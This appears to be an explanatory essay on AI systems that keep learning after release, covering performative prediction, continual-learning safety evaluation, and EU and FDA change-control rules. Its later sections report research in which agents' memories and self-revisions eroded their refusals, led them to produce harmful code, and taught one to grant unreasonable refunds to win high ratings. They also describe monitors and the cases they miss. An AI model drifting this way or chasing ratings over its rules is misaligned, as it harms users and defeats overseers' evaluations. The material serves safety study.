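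Critics objected to the comparison with animals. Andrew Berry, a biologist at Harvard, told Gizmodo that the parallel was "bereft of meaning". Animals pass their genes from parent to offspring, whereas a company can change every copy of its software at once. He recommended the history of technology as a better guide. Anne Washington, who studies data policy, preferred ethnography and wanted researchers to ask who made a machine, who bought it and why. Rahwan and colleagues had already acknowledged that an update can spread a change in one driverless car to millions of others. Berry's objection is therefore a reason not to take "evolution" literally, but the office can still usefully ask what its sorter inherited from the bank's.

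Rahwan went on to direct the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, as Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports. The centre's description of its work, *Concept 1*, still uses the four questions to organise the field. The questions are more useful as a checklist than as a theory, because they don't predict what any particular machine will do. Some later work on world models fits the programme well even where it doesn't use the name. For example, Richens and colleagues recover an agent's model from its choices alone.

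*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues that behavioural tests generally don't help settle whether a language model has a world model. This is true of ordinary test scores, because a patchwork of rules can achieve them too. But well-chosen tests, such as the detours, can distinguish a patchwork from a coherent model, though they can't show where in a network the model is or which feature to change to correct a mistake.

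### When a learner changes what it learns from

A sorter that learns in use may also change how customers behave, and so change its own future training data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a mathematical framework for such cases, in which releasing a model changes the data it is meant to predict.

Suppose the sorter also estimates p, the share of next month's messages that will ask for refunds, and the office uses this estimate to decide how many clerks should handle them. With more clerks, refunds arrive sooner, and more customers ask for one. In this invented office, the true share next month is

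0.3 + 0.5p

Before the office used the estimates, 30% of messages asked for refunds, so the sorter's first estimate is 0.3. The office assigns clerks accordingly, and the share rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The office retrains the sorter on that month's messages, the new estimate of 0.45 raises the share to 0.525, and so on:

0.3 → 0.45 → 0.525 → 0.5625 → ... → 0.6

Each retraining halves the estimate's distance from 0.6. At 0.6 the estimate produces the share it predicts, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so further retraining changes nothing. Such a model is called performatively stable.

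The sorter ends at 0.6 partly because of how customers respond to quicker refunds, which the 0.5 in the formula describes. The first data set can't explain the result, because it contained 30% refund requests. The network's final weights produce the estimate of 0.6, but they can't explain on their own why the sorter ended there. If an identical sorter started with the same data in an office where the true share was 0.3 + 0.2p, it would end at 0.375. In the original office, even a sorter that started at 0.9 would go to 0.75, then 0.675, and eventually 0.6.

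An investigator could find the 0.5 without opening the sorter. When the estimate rose by 0.15, from 0.3 to 0.45, the true share rose by 0.075, half as much. But a faulty batch of kettles could also have raised refund requests, so a better test would vary the number of clerks at random and see how the requests change.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, gives the standard condition for convergence to a single stable point:

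ε < γ/β

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. With the squared error used here, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be less than 1, and the office's value of 0.5 meets that condition. If a forecast of long queues instead kept people away, with 1.2 fewer people coming for each extra person forecast, every retraining would overshoot by more than the last.

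A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that retraining works well in a simple setting where the model shifts only the average of the data, but can miss the best solution when it also changes their spread. Suppose the share of refund requests still averages 0.3 + 0.5p but also varies from month to month, with a standard deviation of 0.5p. The average squared error is then

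(0.3 + 0.5p − p)² + (0.5p)²

The error is 0.09 at the stable estimate of 0.6 but 0.045 at 0.3, the best possible estimate. Retraining therefore doubles the error. Each new version is still the best fit to the most recent data, so someone who examined only the network and that data would find nothing wrong.

Much of the early theory assumed that the data respond smoothly to a model's weights and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which a neural network's loss generally doesn't do. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead assumes that the data respond to the model's predictions, and shows that retraining can then reach a stable point with neural networks too. This assumption is more realistic, because customers never see the weights. It also implies that two sorters with quite different features would change customers' behaviour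 in the same way if they made the same predictions.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects this research to language models. When developers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models wrote, the new models can stop producing some kinds of text. To explain what such a model has lost, people need to know how much of its training text came from earlier models.

### How to test whether one explanation adds nothing

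As with the two-weight model, the current weights are enough to explain what a fixed copy of the sorter does with a particular message, and the environment can be enough to explain where a learner ends up if every learner in it reaches the same end point. Suppose sorter A replaces its estimate each month with the latest true share, while sorter B moves only halfway towards it. Both start at 0.3, in offices whose customers respond with a strength of 0.5 or 0.2:

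| Sorter | Strength 0.5, after one update | Strength 0.2, after one update | Strength 0.5, eventually | Strength 0.2, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.375 |

An investigator has to know both the sorter and the office to predict the estimate after one update. The eventual estimate doesn't depend on whether the sorter is A or B. But a frozen sorter would stay at 0.3 in either office, so explaining the eventual estimate still requires knowing that the sorter learns.

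With real networks, nobody knows in advance which facts matter. Researchers could find out by training copies with different starting weights or designs in offices whose customers behave differently, then moving half the copies to other offices after several months. The move matters because a network's weights contain traces of the office where it learned, so without it, measuring the inside would partly mean measuring the environment.

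The researchers would then make three sets of predictions about how each copy will sort messages in the coming months. The first would use only measurements from inside the network, the second only records of its behaviour and surroundings, and the third both. If the third set were no more accurate than the second, the internal measurements would add nothing for this purpose. Comparing the third set with the first would show in the same way whether the records add anything.

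Such a result would apply only to the questions and tools the researchers had tested. Features that didn't help predict next month's sorting might still help an engineer fix a mistake, and a better probe might find something the first one missed. To test whether the inside helps with repairs, the researchers could give two teams of engineers the same faulty sorters and let only one team look at the activations. If both teams fixed the faults equally quickly and caused the same number of new ones, looking at the activations wouldn't have helped with repairs either.

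## Whether a system that learns in use can be checked before release

An office wants to find faults in its sorting system before its customers do. But if the system keeps learning after release, most customers will deal with versions that didn't exist when the office tested it.

### What a test result applies to

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it, and then learns from its users. Some users are security professionals who object to refusals because they have a legitimate need. The assistant learns that agreeing after an objection usually satisfies people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. The evaluators'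 report was correct when they wrote it but no longer describes the assistant, even though nobody attacked it.

Barez worries less about written memory, because people can delete a harmful document. But notes that a frozen model gathers after testing can also change its behaviour.

Evaluators could respond by testing how a system changes as well as what it does on release day. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose putting copies of a system through long simulated deployments, some with ordinary users and some with hostile ones. Evaluators would pause the learning at intervals to test each copy, then use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change. This is the best available reply to Barez, although he co-wrote the paper and it builds on his argument more than it rebuts it.

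Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update if it learns separately from each user. If 10,000 offices each had their own version, updated nightly, testing every version on 1,000 messages would take 10 million test messages a night. A computer could sort that many short messages, but human experts couldn't probe 10,000 models a night for dangerous knowledge.

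Simulated deployments give limited assurance. If 300 of them all end well, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such deployments go wrong, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This estimate applies to real deployments only if real users behave like the simulated ones.

A learning system may also have several possible end points, and tests that always start in similar conditions may find only one. Suppose an agent grants a share x of doubtful refund requests, and each round of feedback changes that share to 3x² − 2x³. An agent that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, then 0.28, and eventually grants none. One that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, then 0.72, and eventually grants them all. Evaluators who started every run below 0.5 would never see an agent end up granting every request, however many runs they made. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that some systems may magnify tiny differences,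 as the weather does, so that forecasts fail beyond a certain point in time.

### The risk from a hundred updates

Suppose the office tests every nightly update, but each update has a 1% chance of containing a regression that the tests miss. A regression is the loss of something that the sorter used to do correctly. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one missed regression in n updates is

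1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of at least one missed regression is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After a year of nightly updates, it is 97%. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 updates, the office would need p to be about 0.05%, or one missed regression in 2,000 updates.

Failures in real updates share causes, such as the same test set or the same clerk who misfiles messages. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests have a blind spot. If they do, each update has a 10% chance of a missed regression, and if they don't, the tests miss nothing. The average risk per update is still 1%, but the chance of at least one missed regression in 100 updates falls to about 10%. The expected number is still one, although the office will usually have none and will have about ten if the blind spot exists.

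Shared causes make regressions less likely but more severe, which matters most to a developer with many customers. If 1,000 offices update independently, about ten have a new regression each night. If they all rely on the same test set, there is a 90% chance that no office ever has a regression and a 10% chance that about 100 offices have a new one every night.

Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, reduces the time that customers are exposed to a regression but not the chance that one gets through. Without rollback, and with independent risks of 1%, the sorter would spend an average of 37% of its first 100 days with at least one regression. If the office noticed each regression after five days and restored the version from before it, the long-run share would be about 5%. But the restored sorter will learn the same fault again if the same clerk keeps making the same corrections.

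### Systems that became less safe as they learned

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter and withdrew it within a day after it posted racist and other abusive messages. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay but overlooked the specific weakness that a group of users exploited. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat them, so the episode is better evidence about hostile users than about learning.

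In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples could make it more willing to carry out harmful requests, even without any hostile users (recounted in *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025). A developer had to start that training deliberately, but more recent experiments have studied agents that revise themselves.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent with frozen weights worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat memories as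 references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

The timing of the decline varied. When language models trained on problems they had set themselves, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent with a memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then abruptly got worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test queries at each check, so the size of the change is uncertain, but their logs record the event that caused it.

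A harmful change can also look harmless to someone who reads it. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds searching for better ways to organise a coding agent's work. The version it chose made three attempts at each problem and combined them. The agent then refused only 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, which are often more harmful when the request is harmful.

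In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of a memory causes the decline or whether any longer prompt would also cause it. They gave agents memories built entirely from harmless web tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful ones. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

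| Model | No memory (%) | With memory (%) | Extra instructions instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control rules out prompt length as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to the content of the memories, which describe how to finish tasks and almost never when to decline them. When the memories also included examples of refusals, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks.

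*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that revised their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that didn't. The agents worked as personal assistants, with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and health records. After a series of ordinary tasks, the researchers switched off the learning and gave both versions new tasks that they could complete safely. The agents that had learned failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, and the others in none.

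That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the unchanged agent was safe and the changed one wasn't. Across all the candidate tasks they tried, the changed agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). The eight-point difference is a fairer estimate, though these tasks also came from a search for failures, and language models judged the results. In the 720 selected tests, learning also raised task completion from 36% to 47%, so an office that measured only completed work might well accept the updates.

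### Training that preserved refusals

Learning doesn't have to weaken refusals. Alssum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. It complied with 0.5% when they used a form of replay with 250 stored safety examples and the refusing model's original outputs for them. With replay, the model scored 22.0% on maths problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

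Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, did much worse, with 44.8% compliance. Distillation from the earlier model needed no stored safety examples and reduced compliance to 2.7%. But when a fifth of the new training data was harmful, compliance rose to 55.6% under distillation, while replay kept it at 3.5%.

Replay also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the model trained with replay refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with distillation. Each model was fine-tuned only once, which is not enough to infer that 250 examples would protect a model through hundreds of nightly updates.

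The kind of training matters too. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code. They report that models with 7 and 32 billion weights improved at mathematics or coding while staying at least as safe on five sets of harmful prompts.

They also prove that safety stays the same under certain conditions. In their theory, training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by exp(g/β), where g is its success rate and β controls how far the model may move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model writes code carefully half the time and carelessly half the time. Careful code is always safe and careless code is safe half the time, so 75% of its code is safe. If both kinds pass the checks equally often, training doesn't change that percentage.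 But if careless code passes 90% of the time and careful code 60%, then with β = 0.3 the careless share rises to 73% and the safe share falls to 63%.

The guarantee therefore holds only if success and safety are unrelated. It also treats each request separately, so it leaves out the interference through shared weights that causes forgetting. The experiments give better evidence than the proof does that this kind of training can preserve refusals.

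### Limits, tests, rollback and monitoring

An office that lets its sorter learn can restrict what may change. It might freeze most of the weights, forbid changes to certain instructions, or require a person's approval for every refund, whatever the sorter has learned. A rule about refunds is dependable because it doesn't rely on the network, but it covers only harms that someone thought of. Freezing some parts also doesn't prevent problems in the parts that can still change. In one of the agents that Das and colleagues studied, a new tool removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

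The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the version that evaluators tested. Choosing the measure of drift is difficult. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks for something harmful, and an update cuts the chance of a refusal from 99% to 1% without changing any other response. The KL divergence between the two versions is about 4.5 on that message but only 0.0045 averaged over all messages. A limit of 0.01 on the average would allow the update, so the scheme needs separate limits for rare but important messages.

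Testing each update before it takes effect can catch such a change if the tests include the right messages. Tests are less likely to catch faults that appear only occasionally. If an update makes the sorter mishandle one refund request in 200, a test with 300 refund requests has a 22% chance of missing the fault. Tests can also miss a slow decline. If they pass any update that lowers accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points, accuracy could fall by 20 points over 100 updates, unless the tests also compare each version with the original release.

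If an update fails in use, the office needs a complete earlier version to go back to. For an agent, that means the weights, instructions, memory and tools, all from the same moment, because an old memory may refer to a tool that has since changed. Rollback can't recall an email or recover a refund, and it discards good lessons along with bad ones. Removing only the cause would be better, but the office has to find it first. Das and colleagues' comparison links failures to the learning process as a whole, and they leave tracing each failure to a particular note or tool for future work.

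Monitoring a system in use can find faults that the tests missed. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads one model's written reasoning and blocks responses that seem likely to cause harm. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

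Barez hopes that developers will eventually monitor the internal mechanisms of refusal after each update, to notice damage before behaviour changes. But reused probes can fail after an update, as earlier sections described, and circuits are also hard to monitor. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that a single model can have several circuits for refusal, and that their components shift during safety training. A model that loses one known circuit may therefore still refuse.

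Pacchiardi and colleagues propose connecting monitoring to the other safeguards. A system would stop accumulating experience once it reached the limit of reliable forecasts, and an automatic breaker would pause or reverse its learning if its behaviour became hard to predict. For the customer-service agent, the breaker would have had to react to a single refund and a high rating, which most monitors would have recorded as a success.

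### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act has provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn, so Barez overstates the case in writing that current governance frameworks assume a clear line between development and deployment. The office's sorter would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants generally would.

Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate feedback loops in which such a system's biased outputs could influence its later inputs, or to reduce them as far as possible. Developers must take suitable countermeasures against any that remain. A hiring system that learned only from the applicants it had recommended would have such a loop.

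A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. Under Article 43(4), it needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The Act therefore allows an assessor to approve a range of future behaviour along with the first version. It doesn't specify how wide that range may be or how many updates it may cover. The provider needs a new assessment if the system drifts outside its documented range and no longer meets the requirements, but this depends on someone noticing the drift.

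In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amending law postponing these duties had come into force. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

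The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, reissued in August 2025, asks for three things in a plan:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the standards that it must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together

The plan should also state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether they will differ between hospitals. If a change fails to meet its standards, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. The plan is in effect a legally approved update gate, and like any other gate, it can let a harmful change through if the agreed tests don't measure the harm.

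One early example is Caption Guidance, software that tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before section 515C existed, and noted in its January 2021 action plan for medical AI that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The agency relied partly on a study in which eight nurses without expertise in ultrasound used the software and five cardiologists judged their images. A manufacturer can repeat a test like that for each new version, because the task stays the same and experts can recognise a good image. The developer of a general-purpose assistant that learns from its users can't list in advance all the tasks it will need to test.
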